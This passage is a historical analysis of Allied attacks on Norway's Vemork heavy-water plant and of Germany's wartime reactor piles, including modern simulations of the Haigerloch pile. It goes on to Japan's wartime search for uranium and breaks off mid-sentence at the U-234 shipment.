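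Fandom's *Norwegian heavy water sabotage* gives the Vemork plant a capacity of 12 tons a year. This is almost certainly a misplaced decimal point, since the plant's rate in early 1942 was 100 kg a month, or 1.2 tons a year. Twelve tons would also have been close to physically impossible. Electrolysis takes roughly 6 kilowatt-hours per liter of water, so Vemork's 60-megawatt power station could have split about 88,000 tons of water a year. That much water contains 13 tons of heavy water, and the plant would have had to capture over 90% of it.

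### The decision to attack

In the summer of 1941, Tronstad, who was working for the Norwegian resistance, told the British that Germany wanted more heavy water. He escaped to Britain that autumn. Brun later supplied photographs and sketches of the plant. Einar Skinnarland, a local man trained in Britain, parachuted home in the spring of 1942 to report on German activity around Rjukan.

British intelligence knew far less about what the heavy water was for. By May 1942 it had confirmed only that German nuclear research was continuing. But the British government's Maud Committee had concluded in July 1941 that a heavy-water pile of Halban's type could make plutonium for a bomb. Nuclear research was also the only plausible reason for Germany to want so much heavy water. In April or May 1942, the British decided to stop the Norwegian production.

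Tronstad argued against bombing. A hit on the ammonia tanks could kill many people in Rjukan, and the high-concentration cells were in a basement under layers of concrete and steel. The British chose to send soldiers instead.

### Operation Freshman

Four Norwegians parachuted onto the Hardanger Plateau, west of Rjukan, on 18 October 1942 to prepare a landing site. One of them, Helberg, recalls in *The Vemork Action* that they landed in the wrong place with more equipment than they could carry at once. They had to cover each stretch of the route twice and took over two weeks to reach the area.

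On the night of 19 November, two Halifax bombers left Scotland, each towing a glider. The 34 men in the gliders were to land near a road, march to Vemork and blow up the heavy-water plant. They were then to walk to Sweden in civilian clothes. According to Science Norway's *Heavy water mission that failed*, they could not ski and had learned only a few Norwegian phrases, such as "I'm going to the dentist".

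Neither glider reached the landing site. One bomber failed to find it and turned back, but the icy tow rope snapped near the coast and the glider crashed. The other bomber and its glider also crashed, probably because of ice and bad weather. All 34 men in the gliders and the seven crew of the second bomber died. According to Science Norway, nine men survived the first glider crash and 14 the second. The Germans killed all 23 under Hitler's order to execute captured commandos.

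The operation destroyed no heavy water and made the next attack harder. In the wreckage, the Germans found a map that marked Vemork as the target. They searched every house in Rjukan, increased the guard at the plant and laid mines around it.

### Operation Gunnerside

The four Norwegians stayed on the plateau through the winter, living mostly on reindeer. Six more, led by 23-year-old Joachim Rønneberg, parachuted in on the night of 16–17 February 1943. Nine of the ten men took part in the attack on the night of 27–28 February.

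The party had considered crossing the suspension bridge, but that meant killing the German guards, and Rønneberg feared that the Germans would shoot any Norwegian workers who saw the killings. Helberg went out in daylight and found a way down into the gorge below the bridge and up the other side, a route that a contact at the plant had called impossible. That night the party climbed through the gorge and followed an unguarded railroad track to the factory fence. They all wore British uniforms to make reprisals against local people less likely.

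Five men covered the guards' barracks while the other four headed for the basement. Two crawled in through a cable tunnel and a third climbed in through a window. They attached about 4.5 kg of explosives to the 18 high-concentration cells and shortened the fuses from two minutes to 30 seconds. The machinery was so loud that a German guard who came out after the explosion only looked around with a flashlight and went back inside. Nobody fired a shot, and all the attackers escaped, five of them by skiing to Sweden.

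The usual estimate is that the explosion destroyed 500 kg of heavy water. Segalstad (2013), in *Notes on the history of nuclear physics*, refers instead to cells and tanks holding 900 liters. If pure, that would be nearly a ton, or nine to ten months' production, an unlikely amount to find at a plant that was sending its product to Germany. The two figures would agree if the 900 liters included partly enriched water.

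Accounts of how long the plant was out of action also differ. The National Museum of Nuclear Science and History says it was running again by May, while Hydro writes that production restarted during the next six months. Njølstad and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing the equipment, which was out of action for six to eight weeks, from the output, which stopped for five months. Repaired cells cannot produce pure heavy water until the concentration has built up again at every stage. At 100 kg a month, Germany lost another 500 kg over those five months, bringing the total loss to about a ton.

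### The bombing of November 1943

The Germans improved Vemork's defenses so much that British planners thought another ground attack would be extremely difficult. Groves, who resented British control of operations in Norway, wanted heavy bombers to attack the plant. The US Eighth Air Force bombed it in daylight on 16 November 1943. Njølstad and colleagues count 173 aircraft over the valley and 21 Norwegian dead, while the National Museum of Nuclear Science and History gives 140 aircraft and 22 dead.

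Tronstad's warnings proved right. The bombs killed civilians and damaged the factory, the power station and its water pipes, but hardly touched the cells in the basement. Even so, the raid ended heavy-water production at Vemork for the rest of the war. The Germans expected more bombing, and according to Waltham, they decided to leave mainly because they feared for the plant's explosives production. Heavy water had been cheap because it was a by-product, but by continuing to make it there, Germany risked losing a more valuable factory.

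### The sinking of the *Hydro*

Early in 1944 the Germans prepared to move the equipment and the remaining heavy water to Germany. The barrels of heavy water would go by rail to Lake Tinn and cross it on the *Hydro*, a ferry that also carried passengers. The local resistance doubted that destroying the barrels was worth the reprisals and radioed London to ask. London replied that it was "very important to destroy the heavy water".

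Three men boarded the ferry the night before it sailed and left a time bomb in the bottom of the hull. They had chosen a Sunday, when fewer passengers travelled, and set the bomb to go off over deep water so that the Germans could not recover the barrels. The *Hydro* sank on the morning of 20 February 1944, killing 14 Norwegians and four German soldiers.

*Hitler's Sunken Secret*, by ProMare, the archaeological group that explored the wreck, reports that analysis confirmed the ferry's cargo was heavy water. The concentration in the barrel the group raised matched the German records. The lack of guards on the ferry had led to suspicions that the barrels were decoys. According to NOVA, some floated after the sinking, and the Germans recovered them and sent them to Berlin. Some of the barrels were only half full, and a half-full barrel floats even if it contains heavy water.

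The cargo was about 15 tons of liquid containing roughly 500 kg of heavy water, an average concentration of just over 3%. Most barrels held only 0.5% to 1% heavy water. If nine-tenths of the liquid had been at 1%, that part would have contained just 135 kg, so a few richer barrels must have held most of the heavy water. All this heavy water was a tenth of the 5 tons that Heisenberg and Döpel thought a first reactor would need, which makes it hard to accept ProMare's claim that the sinking ensured the failure of Germany's nuclear ambitions.

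### How much the operations denied Germany

| Operation | Date | Deaths | Heavy water denied to Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| French loan | March 1940 | none | 185 kg |
| Freshman | 19 November 1942 | 41 Allied soldiers and airmen | none |
| Gunnerside | 27–28 February 1943 | none | about 500 kg destroyed and 500 kg not produced |
| American bombing | 16 November 1943 | 21 or 22 Norwegians | all later production |
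| Sinking of the *Hydro* | 20 February 1944 | 14 Norwegians, 4 Germans | about 500 kg, less any recovered |

Brun calculated after the war that Germany received 2.5 tons of heavy water from Vemork and might have received twice as much without the Allied attacks. The Gunnerside raid and the sinking of the ferry account for about 1.5 tons of the difference. The remaining ton equals ten months of production at 100 kg a month, which is a reasonable estimate of the output lost when production ended after the bombing.

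Brun's estimate would have been too low if the planned expansion had succeeded. At 4 tons a year, Vemork could have made 5 tons in 15 months. But the exchange plant was late even before the first attack, so the attacks were only part of the reason output never reached that level.

### Heavy water made in Germany

From the start, Germany considered making its own heavy water. The Army first tried to copy Norwegian electrolysis, but its 1942 review concluded that Germany lacked the cheap electricity to do this on a large scale. The more promising idea was to attach exchange or distillation equipment to existing chemical works and power stations. This equipment would raise the concentration of heavy water to between 1% and 10%, and other processes would complete the enrichment.

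At the end of 1941 Harteck and the Munich chemist Klaus Clusius proposed building a plant in Germany. The Army preferred to keep expanding Vemork because it was cheaper.

After the attacks on Vemork, the project had to start under much worse conditions. Waltham blames much of the delay on bitter disputes with I.G. Farben over prices and patents. Air raids also drove the research groups out of Hamburg and Berlin. The existing heavy water gradually lost purity as it absorbed moisture from the air, so chemists tried to build a small repurification plant with equipment taken from Norway.

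A better process did exist in Germany by 1943. Karl-Hermann Geib, a chemist at the Leuna works, found a way to move deuterium between water and hydrogen sulfide:

H₂O + HDS → HDO + H₂S

Water takes up more deuterium from hydrogen sulfide when cold than when hot. The gas can therefore pick up deuterium from hot water, deliver it to cold water and be reused. Unlike the exchange process at Vemork, this method needs no catalyst, and no electrolysis to supply the gas. An American, Jerome Spevack, developed it independently, and it became the basis of the large postwar plants in North America. Germany never used it during the war. It came too late to be of much help to a project that had not yet built a plant using methods it already knew.

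### Did the Allies need to keep attacking?

By the autumn of 1942, before the first attack on Vemork, Speer had given up on building a bomb during the war because the physicists had told him it would take at least three or four years. The Allies' attacks could therefore only hold back the smaller German effort to build a reactor. From the spring of 1943, the British increasingly believed that Germany did not expect to have a bomb in time, but the two operations that killed Norwegian civilians came later.

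One explanation is that the Allies were too secretive with each other. Officials kept evidence of Speer's decision within a small circle and did not act on it. They never told Tronstad, their main adviser on Vemork, that a heavy-water reactor could make plutonium for a bomb. Even the physicist Niels Bohr, who reached Britain in 1943, did not know this. The physicists who did understand this route failed to explain to the attack planners how many years it would take. On this argument, better-informed planners could have timed the raids better and avoided the deadliest ones.

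The numbers available by late 1942 support much of this criticism. Halban and Kowarski estimated that a working pile would need 3 to 6 tons of heavy water, and Vemork was making 100 kg a month. At that rate Germany would have needed two and a half to five years to collect enough for one small reactor, and then more time to make plutonium. For comparison, the 10-megawatt heavy-water pile that the Allies designed for Canada in 1944 would have needed over two years to make 6 kg of plutonium at Hanford's rate of production per megawatt.

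But planners could not safely assume that output would stay at 100 kg a month. They knew that Germany was trying to increase it, and the planned rate would have produced enough for a reactor in only about a year. They also could not rule out a hidden plant in Germany. Another fear was that Germany might use a reactor to make radioactive poison, which would not take the years of work needed for a bomb. These were good reasons to attack in 1942. Gunnerside was even easier to justify, because it used a small force against a precise target and put few civilians at risk.

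The bombing is harder to defend. It came after British fears had eased, and Tronstad had correctly predicted that it would kill civilians and miss the cells. Its best justification is that the expansion might still have succeeded if the plant had kept running.

That reason no longer applied to the ferry, since production had already stopped. Sinking it was probably unnecessary to prevent a bomb, but there was a better case for sinking it to prevent any German reactor from working. Germany had already received 2.5 tons, and the 500 kg on board would have brought its total to 3 tons, the bottom of the range that Halban and Kowarski had calculated.

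## What the loss of heavy water did to the German reactor work

Germany received about 2.5 tons of heavy water from Norway, and its physicists never built a pile that could sustain a chain reaction. With more heavy water, they probably would have. It is less clear that this would have brought Germany closer to a bomb, because the government had decided to keep the project small before the Allies first attacked Vemork.

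### The meeting with Speer

In the first week of June 1942, Heisenberg presented the uranium work to Speer and his staff. According to Reed, the audience included Diebner, Harteck, Hahn, the head of Army Ordnance and the field marshal in charge of aircraft production. Heisenberg discussed military uses of fission but advised that Germany could not make a bomb, because it had no way to enrich uranium on a large scale.

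He was right about enrichment. Electricity for the American calutron plant had cost nearly $8 million by September 1945, about twice the German project's entire budget at the 1940 exchange rate. But his objection did not apply to plutonium made in a pile, which the Army's review had mentioned that February.

Speer approved only some construction, including a bunker for a large pile at the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin. Popp and colleagues write that he launched the far more expensive V-2 rocket program only after this meeting convinced him that a bomb was hopeless. The first attempt to attack Vemork came five months after the meeting.

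### The heavy-water piles

The table follows Reed's survey of wartime piles. The L experiments took place in Leipzig and the G experiments at Diebner's Army site in Gottow. Heisenberg's Berlin group ran the B experiments and moved to Haigerloch in southern Germany for the last one.

| Pile | Date | Uranium metal | Heavy water | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-IV | May–June 1942 | over 0.75 tons of powder | 0.14 tons | more neutrons came out than the source supplied |
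| G-II | April 1943 | 0.23 tons (108 cubes) | 0.2 tons, frozen | better than any earlier pile |
| G-III | late 1943 | 0.56 tons (240 cubes) | 0.59 tons | better than G-II |
| B-VI | spring 1944 | 0.9–2.1 tons of plates | 1.5 tons | best with the plates 18 cm apart |
| B-VII | late 1944 | 1.25 tons of plates | 1.5 tons | better again, with graphite around the pile |
| B-VIII | February–April 1945 | 1.5 tons (664 cubes) | 1.5 tons | the closest to a chain reaction |

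L-IV was a sphere about 80 cm across with a neutron source at the center. Waltham puts the increase in neutrons at 13%. Fermi's graphite piles reached a similar stage that summer, and Popp and colleagues describe the two programs as roughly level until then. But Fermi's pile contained about 32 tons of graphite, while L-IV held 140 kg of heavy water. After the test, Heisenberg and Döpel estimated that a working pile would need 10 tons of metal and 5 tons of heavy water, about 36 times as much heavy water as L-IV held.

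Some of the figures for the Gottow piles are doubtful. Reed gives the heavy water in G-II as both 200 kg and 600 liters, but he reports a sphere 75 cm across, which would hold only about 220 liters. He also calls a 6% increase in G-III the best result yet, but Waltham gives a higher percentage for L-IV. The two percentages may not measure the same thing.

The size of these piles did not depend directly on how much heavy water Germany had. Vemork stopped producing in November 1943, so nearly all of the 2.5 tons must have reached Germany by the end of that year. G-III used less than a quarter of it. The first pile with 1.5 tons could not be built until the spring of 1944, when Speer's bunker was ready, almost two years after he had approved it. Even then, neither group put all of Germany's heavy water into one pile.

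### How close Haigerloch came

In January 1945, with the Soviet army approaching, the Berlin group packed up its pile. The materials went first to Diebner's new laboratory at Stadtilm, which delayed the group for most of February. At Haigerloch the group hung 664 of Diebner's uranium cubes on 78 wires inside a metal vessel in a rock cellar. A layer of graphite around the vessel reflected some escaping neutrons back, and a tank of ordinary water surrounded the graphite. The physicists pumped in the heavy water gradually and watched the neutron count rise, but the vessel filled up before the reaction could sustain itself.

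For years the standard analysis of this pile was Grasso, Oppici and colleagues (2009), in *A Neutronics Study*. They simulated it with software for modern reactors and got a k of about 0.86. This seemed to match the wartime measurement, a neutron multiplication of 6.7. If each neutron leads to k neutrons in the next generation, k² in the one after that and so on, the total multiplication M is:

M = 1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

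An M of 6.7 gives a k of 0.85. The study attributed the low k to the spacing of the cubes. Neutrons needed to travel about 11 cm through heavy water to slow down fully, but the gaps between cubes were only 5 to 8 cm.

Later simulations gave values of k much closer to 1. Park (2022), in *New Neutronics Analysis of Heisenberg's B-VIII Reactor*, calculated 0.958. Wiesenmüller, Huaccho Zavala and colleagues (2025), in *Serpent 2 simulations of the historic Haigerloch B8 nuclear reactor of 1945*, got 0.952 with different software. Park, Zhao and colleagues, in *Nuclear Forensics of the B8*, got 0.938 after including the impurities in the uranium and the poor quality of the German graphite.

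The 2009 study's result was too low because its model replaced each chain of cubes with a cylinder containing an even mixture of uranium, aluminum and heavy water. Mixing the uranium into the moderator exposes more neutrons to capture by uranium-238, the problem that cubes are meant to avoid. The physicist Milan Pešić confirmed this when he reproduced the old result by modeling the pile with the mixture, then got 0.945 by modeling it with separate cubes.

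The match with the wartime measurement was also an accident. Park, Zhao and colleagues found in Heisenberg's postwar account that 6.7 was the ratio between neutron counts just outside the graphite and outside the water tank. It was not the total multiplication M, so the formula above does not apply to it. Wiesenmüller and colleagues still treat it as M and suggest that contaminated heavy water or a faulty measurement explains the gap. Misreading the ratio as M is a better explanation, because Heisenberg also reported a k of 1.11 for an infinitely large pile of this design, close to the 1.116 in the simulation by Park, Zhao and colleagues.

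Those two values of k also show that the pile was too small. Dividing 0.938 by 1.116 gives 0.84, so 16% of the neutrons leaked out or ended up in the reflector. To reach a k of 1, the pile had to be large enough to cut that loss to about 10%.

The cubes were too close together, largely because of the heavy-water shortage. Park, Zhao and colleagues calculate that the best arrangement had 18.6 times as much heavy water as uranium by volume, compared with 13.3 at Haigerloch. Even in an infinite pile, that change would have raised k by only 0.011. Wiesenmüller and colleagues varied the spacing while holding the amount of heavy water fixed, and found that the actual spacing was close to the best.

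Heisenberg thought he had needed only a little more material. In 1947 he wrote that a relatively small amount of uranium would probably have been enough. The following year he estimated that the pile's volume had to grow by "not quite half", which would have meant about 2,100 liters of heavy water instead of 1,400. According to *Heisenberg's reactor equation and his last reactor project B8* (2025), he reached this estimate by treating the cylindrical pile as a sphere, relying on a result from his 1939 theory. The simulations suggest he was too optimistic.

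### Whether pooling the cubes would have worked

While tracing the history of a uranium cube he received in 2013, the physicist Timothy Koeth found American documents about roughly 400 more cubes that had belonged to Diebner's group. Koeth and Hiebert (2019), in *Tracking the journey of a uranium cube*, concluded that these and the Haigerloch cubes together would have been "more than enough" to make the Haigerloch pile critical. They reasoned that the design might have worked with 50% more cubes, about 1,000 in all, and that the rival groups had about 1,060 between them.

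In a reply that year, Reed calculated that all these cubes weighed about 2.5 tons, far less than the uranium in Chicago Pile 1. That comparison is not decisive, because Chicago Pile 3, which used heavy water instead of graphite, went critical with the same amount of uranium as in the cubes, although it had four times as much heavy water as Haigerloch.

Park tested the claim directly in 2022 by adding 470 cubes to his model of the pile.

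| Arrangement | Cubes | Heavy water, liters | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| As built | 664 | 1,304 | 0.958 |
| Extra cubes in the same tank | 1,134 | tank full | 0.951 |
| Original cubes, better spaced | 664 | 1,500 | 0.965 |
| All the cubes, better spaced | 1,134 | 1,500 | 0.968 |
| Smallest critical pile | 1,134 | 2,509 | 1.001 |

The extra cubes alone did not help, and with the heavy water still at 1,500 liters, even the best arrangement of all the cubes closed only about a quarter of the gap to 1. The later model by Park, Zhao and colleagues is less favorable. It requires 1,500 cubes and 3,390 liters of heavy water, or slightly fewer cubes and more heavy water. Koeth and Hiebert co-authored that study, which contradicts their 2019 claim.

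The estimates disagree much more about uranium than about heavy water. Wiesenmüller and colleagues found that as few as 430 cubes, about a ton of metal, could come very close to criticality in 3,162 liters. They therefore concluded that Germany had more than enough uranium. But that design assumes pure heavy water, and American chemists who tested samples from Haigerloch in 1947 found them only 96.8% pure. In the same model, replacing heavy water that contained 5% ordinary water with pure heavy water raised k for the original pile from 0.952 to 0.982. When Wiesenmüller and colleagues kept the impure water and enlarged the pile, k reached only 0.998 even with 1,344 cubes, just short of criticality.

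The required uranium ranges from 430 to 1,500 cubes, depending on the assumptions, but every critical or nearly critical design needs at least 2,500 liters of heavy water. Pooling the uranium could have helped if the groups had shared their heavy water as well, but Heisenberg's team took only about half of the supply at Stadtilm. Park, Zhao and colleagues estimate that Germany obtained a total of about 2,640 liters during the war, at the purity of the Haigerloch samples. If none of it had been lost, that would have been just enough in Park's 2022 model but well short of enough in the newer one.

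### What an undamaged Vemork could have delivered

At its rate of 100 kg a month, Vemork would have needed 50 months to make the 5 tons that Heisenberg and Döpel wanted. Starting in July 1942, just after L-IV, it would have finished at the end of August 1946. But Germany may already have had roughly a ton in July 1942, because the plant had been running at about that rate since late 1941, after a year and a half of lower output.

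The table below assumes that it did, and that there were no attacks. It includes the steady rate of 100 kg and two higher rates that start in January 1943. Popp and colleagues report that Harteck's improved process eventually reached 180 kg a month, and the Army had planned for 4 to 5 tons a year. The last column uses the newer simulation's requirement of 3,390 liters, which contains about 3.6 tons of pure heavy water.

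| Output, kg a month | Months to make 5 tons from nothing | Date with 5 tons | Date with 3.6 tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | October 1945 | September 1944 |
| 180 | 28 | July 1944 | December 1943 |
| 330–420 | 12–15 | September–November 1943 | May–July 1943 |

The dates in the bottom row are too early because the new exchange plant was running late. A further six-month delay would move the dates for 5 tons to early 1944.

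A simpler check is to add back the heavy water that the Allies destroyed. The 500 kg on the ferry would have raised Germany's total from 2,640 liters to about 3,100, still short of the 3,390 needed for a critical pile. The 500 kg destroyed in the Gunnerside raid would have raised it further to nearly 3,600, which was enough. Brun's figure for German deliveries is a little lower, and by that figure Germany would also have needed some of the output lost while the plant was under repair.

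Extra heavy water would not have helped immediately. Diebner's largest pile in late 1943 had 240 cubes, while a critical pile needed 1,500, or about 3.5 tons of metal, according to the newer simulation. Germany eventually had enough metal for that, counting Heisenberg's plates, but the two rival groups would have had to pool it. The Berlin bunker was also not ready until the spring of 1944. If Vemork had run undisturbed, Germany could plausibly have had a first critical pile between mid-1944 and early 1945, about two years after Chicago Pile 1.

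### From a first pile to a bomb

The Americans took 32 months to get from Chicago Pile 1 to the Nagasaki bomb, with vastly more money than the Germans had and no air raids. At the same speed, a German pile that went critical in mid-1944 would have led to a bomb in early 1947.

Germany would first have needed a production reactor. Popp and colleagues calculate that a 100-megawatt pile would have taken about 80 days to make the 6 kg of plutonium for one bomb. Such a pile would have had more than 300 times the power of Chicago Pile 3 and would have required a cooling system, much more uranium metal and probably much more heavy water.

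A working reactor would also have needed a way to control the reaction. Reed notes that the German piles had no proper control mechanisms. At Haigerloch the main safeguard was a block of cadmium to throw into the pile in an emergency. Heisenberg expected a pile to stabilize by itself at around 800 °C, because hot uranium captures more neutrons. But neutrons slow down mostly in the moderator, away from the uranium, so Reed thinks this effect would have been far too weak.

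Chemists would then have had to extract the plutonium from intensely radioactive fuel by remote control, behind thick concrete. The bombing would probably have forced the Germans to build the plant in a cavern. Nobody in Germany had any plutonium to practice on. The Americans first made traces of it with a cyclotron, a particle accelerator, but Germany's first sizable cyclotron began working only shortly before the end of the war.

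Weapon design was the least developed part of the German work. Plutonium from a reactor contains an isotope that emits neutrons spontaneously and can set off the reaction too early. The Nagasaki bomb therefore used explosives to crush the plutonium inward, with detonators that had to fire within about a microsecond of each other. German engineers had experience with shaped explosive charges, which might have helped, but they lacked the physics. Germany had no equivalent of the memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who had worked out the basic principles of a uranium bomb in Britain in a few days in 1940. Heisenberg's main description of a nuclear explosive took up half a page of a 42-page report on reactors.

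In August 1945, while interned in England, Heisenberg still mentioned two tons as the critical mass of uranium-235, although the Hiroshima bomb had used 64 kg of enriched uranium. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) defends him by arguing that the estimate was outdated and that he had spent the previous three years on other subjects. Even this defense implies that the project's leading theorist had not been working on a bomb.

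### Did the attacks stop a German bomb?

The best argument that the loss of heavy water mattered is political, since a working pile might have persuaded Speer to change his mind and pay for production reactors. Popp and colleagues do not consider a German plutonium bomb physically or economically impossible, and they say that fear of sabotage led Germany to drop plans for a second stage of heavy-water production in Norway. The attacks may therefore have discouraged expansion as well as destroying what the plant had made.

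The dates make this argument hard to accept. Popp and colleagues think that a few plutonium bombs might have been possible only if a large, coordinated effort had started by about mid-1940. No such effort began, although Vemork was intact for more than two years after that. The Army's review of February 1942 drew on 140 secret reports and praised plutonium as a possible explosive, but it described no experimental work on plutonium. A pile that worked in 1944 would have come far too late to make up for the lack of an early effort.

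Historians still disagree about how hard the scientists were trying. Mark Walker's 2024 book *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, as quoted by Popp and colleagues, concludes that the answer "depends on the meaning of 'try'". Walker argues that the German state never made the necessary industrial effort, but that the scientists made as much progress as they could with the materials they had. Popp and colleagues disagree that the scientists did all they could. They note that German journals published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by members of the project, and that Heisenberg found time to publish a book on cosmic rays. In their view, Germany never started a bomb program, so it is wrong to say that one failed.

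Walker's account fits the reactor work better than it fits the work on the bomb. The physicists kept building piles through air raids and evacuations until weeks before the surrender, and the supply of heavy water limited the last of them. Their papers on other subjects do not prove that they were holding back, since they may have had little to do while waiting for materials. Popp and colleagues have the stronger case on the bomb, because a shortage of heavy water would not have stopped anyone from calculating a critical mass.

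Neither side of the disagreement gives much support to the idea that sabotage prevented a German bomb. By 1945, heavy water was probably the main limit on building a critical pile, and the Allied attacks probably kept Germany from completing one. But the pile would have been an experiment. In its review, the Army had planned to develop a working pile into a power source, especially for ships, and had said it was too early to judge the prospects for an explosive.

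## Japan's search for uranium

Japan had two atomic bomb projects during the war. The physicist Yoshio Nishina led the Army's project, Ni-Go, at the Riken institute in Tokyo. Bunsaku Arakatsu led the Navy's project, F-Go, at Kyoto Imperial University. Unlike Germany, Japan had no working uranium mine and had captured no large stock. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Japanese Atomic Bomb Project* (2016) notes that the Army's first report on a possible bomb, in October 1940, identified uranium as a crucial problem.

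The early experiments used uranium compounds that Japanese firms had bought for pottery glazes. For larger experiments, Nishina asked the Army for two tons of uranium. According to Masakatsu Yamazaki's *日本における戦時核開発と原爆投下の衝撃*, a history of Japan's wartime nuclear work, this may have seemed enough because in the spring of 1943 Nishina's group told the Army that a bomb needed only about 10 kg of uranium enriched to 10% uranium-235. That quantity contains 1 kg of uranium-235, the amount in about 140 kg of natural uranium.

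The estimate was badly wrong. Riken's design was a sphere of enriched uranium oxide mixed with water, in effect a runaway reactor. The group calculated that it would explode with the force of 18,000 tons of conventional explosive, but the heat would have burst the container and stopped the chain reaction long before that. A working bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima needed at least 8.3 tons of natural uranium.

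### Where the Japanese looked

The most promising site was the Kikune mine in Hwanghae province, Korea, then a Japanese colony. The Army hired Satoyasu Iimori, a Riken chemist, to work on its ore, and Yamazaki puts the yield at about 300 kg of uranium oxide, less than the Army wanted. A history of the German submarine U-234 on the website Weapons and Warfare reports that the Army planned to extract 500 kg in 1944 and asked for another 500 before regular mining had begun. General Toranosuke Kawashima, who was in charge of procurement, recalled that he "wanted to cry" when he saw how little the mine produced.

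Iimori also searched Manchuria, China and Malaya but found no uranium ore worth mining, according to a memoir by Nakane (2024), who joined Nishina's project as a new graduate. Iimori turned instead to a heavy black sand that contains traces of uranium and was left over from gold panning in Korea and tin mining in Malaya. Nakane recalls that a factory extracted a large amount of oxide from this sand before an air raid destroyed it in April 1945, but gives no figure.

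In Japan itself, the Army chose Ishikawa, a town in Fukushima prefecture. It planned to collect three tons of samarskite, a dark mineral containing about 20% uranium oxide, which would have yielded 600 kg of oxide. The 20% figure applies only to the mineral itself. A 1955 drilling report by the Geological Survey of Japan, *福島県石川町ウラン鉱試錐調査報告*, describes small, irregular bodies of pegmatite, a coarse-grained rock, that miners had once worked for feldspar and quartz. Uranium minerals were only scattered through them.

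The Army put local women and schoolboys to work there. Kiwamu Ariga, whom Kanda interviewed for *History lesson*, was 14 when he and about 150 classmates dug at the site from April 1945 until the surrender in August. He used a pickaxe. Officials told the boys that a bomb the size of a matchbox could destroy a city, but did not tell them they were digging for uranium. By June the miners had collected about 750 kg of samarskite, containing some 150 kg of oxide. None of it reached Riken, where Nishina had ended the project in May.

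In the spring of 1945, the Navy bought about 100 kg of uranium oxide on the Shanghai black market for Arakatsu. The Los Angeles Times' *New Details Emerge About Japan's Wartime A-Bomb Program* reports a claim by the writer Robert Wilcox that Japan bought $25 million worth of uranium in China. At the American price of 1941, that sum would have paid for about 5,500 tons of black oxide, nearly as much as the Manhattan District obtained from the Congo. There is no trace of such a quantity. If the sum has any basis, it may be a black-market price in inflated wartime currency, converted at an old exchange rate.

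According to the museum's account, search parties also went as far as Mongolia and Burma but found no useful ore. Rider, Hehl and Injerd (2017), in *The "Kuroda Papers"*, refer to a Japanese uranium mining project in Manchuria, citing an American intelligence report sent from Shanghai in 1946. They believe historians have underestimated the Japanese program, but they give no tonnage for this project and acknowledge that it does not appear in the notes they translated, which are from Nishina's wartime meetings with the Army.

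### How much Japan had

The table adds up the amounts for which there are figures, assuming that black oxide is 85% uranium and that 0.71% of the uranium is uranium-235.

| Source | Material obtained | Black oxide, kg | Uranium-235 in it, kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kikune, Korea | oxide | 300 | 1.8 |
| Ishikawa, Japan | 750 kg of samarskite | 150 | 0.9 |
| Shanghai | oxide | 100 | 0.6 |
| Total | | 550 | 3.3 |

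This is close to the estimate of 500 kg in the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Was Japan trying to develop an atomic bomb?*, which draws on an interview with Yamazaki. In his own history, Yamazaki estimates that there was at most about a ton of uranium in all the territory Japan held. An Anglo-American committee had similarly judged in November 1944 that Japan could produce no more than a ton of oxide a year.

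The 550 kg of oxide was about one-eighteenth of the minimum needed for a Hiroshima-type bomb. Yamazaki told the Hiroshima Peace Media Center that a bomb needed more than 100 tons of uranium, which would mean Japan had only about 1/200 of the required amount. His figure corresponds to a separation plant that recovers about 7% of the uranium-235, a more realistic rate for a country building its first such plant.

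Nakane disagrees with the usual view and writes that Japan had enough uranium for several bombs. This is correct by Riken's mistaken estimate of 1 kg of uranium-235 per bomb, since the uranium in the table contained enough for three. But Nakane remembers a different estimate, which was a ton of nearly pure uranium-235 per bomb. Each bomb would then have required at least 140 tons of natural uranium, and even a very productive black-sand factory could hardly have supplied enough for several.

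### Deposits the searchers missed

Japan and Korea had more uranium than the wartime searchers found. Japan began systematic exploration only in 1954. In November 1955 a survey team using vehicle-mounted radiation detectors found an outcrop on the border of Okayama and Tottori prefectures. Hamachi reports in *世界のウラン資源*, a postwar review of world uranium resources, that further exploration there confirmed about 2,000 tons of uranium. That is more than the US Army set out to acquire in 1942, although unmined uranium is much less useful than ore already mined and packed in drums.

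The wartime searchers also looked in the wrong kind of rock. According to the Geological Survey's *最近における日本のウラン鉱床*, the known Japanese sources until 1954 were mainly pegmatites like those at Ishikawa, along with some sands. Pegmatites attract prospectors because they contain large, visible crystals of rare minerals, but the deposits are usually small. In less than ten years of systematic searching, geologists found more than 100 new occurrences and began to concentrate on uranium in layers of sedimentary rock.

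Soviet geologists surveyed the monazite mines of northern Korea in 1947. Monazite is a heavy mineral that contains thorium and some uranium. According to *The Origins, Evolution, and Current Politics of the North Korean Nuclear Program*, North Korea sent monazite and uranium ore concentrates to the Soviet Union in 1949 and 1950 as part payment for weapons. Japan was therefore short of uranium partly because it lacked time and had not prospected enough. Still, the Okayama find came more than a year after the survey began, and wartime Japan would then have needed a mine and a refinery.

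### The German shipment

Japan sought uranium from Germany, which had far more than the Japanese requested. On 7 July 1943 Tokyo cabled its embassy in Berlin to ask about importing ore from Joachimsthal, and American intelligence intercepted the message. The Germans wanted to know what the uranium was for, but Nishina did not want to tell them because he thought they would not welcome a competitor. His assistant Kunihiko Kigoshi suggested a cover story, and in November the Japanese asked for 100 kg of uranium oxide, supposedly as a catalyst for making butanol, an industrial alcohol. Ambassador Hiroshi Oshima pointed out that the earlier request had been for a ton and ordered that amount instead.

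The Germans did not believe the story and refused. According to Weapons and Warfare, they agreed in late 1943 only after Kawashima angrily told them that Japan wanted the uranium for atomic research. The first shipment left Kiel on 30 March 1944 in the Japanese submarine Ro-501, which American forces sank on the way.

What happened to a second submarine is uncertain. Yoichi Yamamoto, an Army officer who had worked on uranium procurement, claimed in 1953 that 500 kg of German uranium oxide reached Japan in 1944. According to Weapons and Warfare, some probably arrived. The evidence is thin, however, and Japan asked Germany for more that December. Even if Yamamoto was right, the delivery would have raised Japan's total to only about a ton.

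The last shipment was 560 kg of uranium oxide in ten cases aboard U-234, a large German submarine. According to ORAU's *U-234* (1997), the submarine left Kristiansand, Norway, on 15 April 1945. Germany surrendered while it was at sea, and its captain gave himself up to the US Navy in May. Two Japanese officers on board killed themselves.

The cargo has inspired many theories about a nearly finished Japanese bomb. A short calculation gives the uranium-235 it contained:

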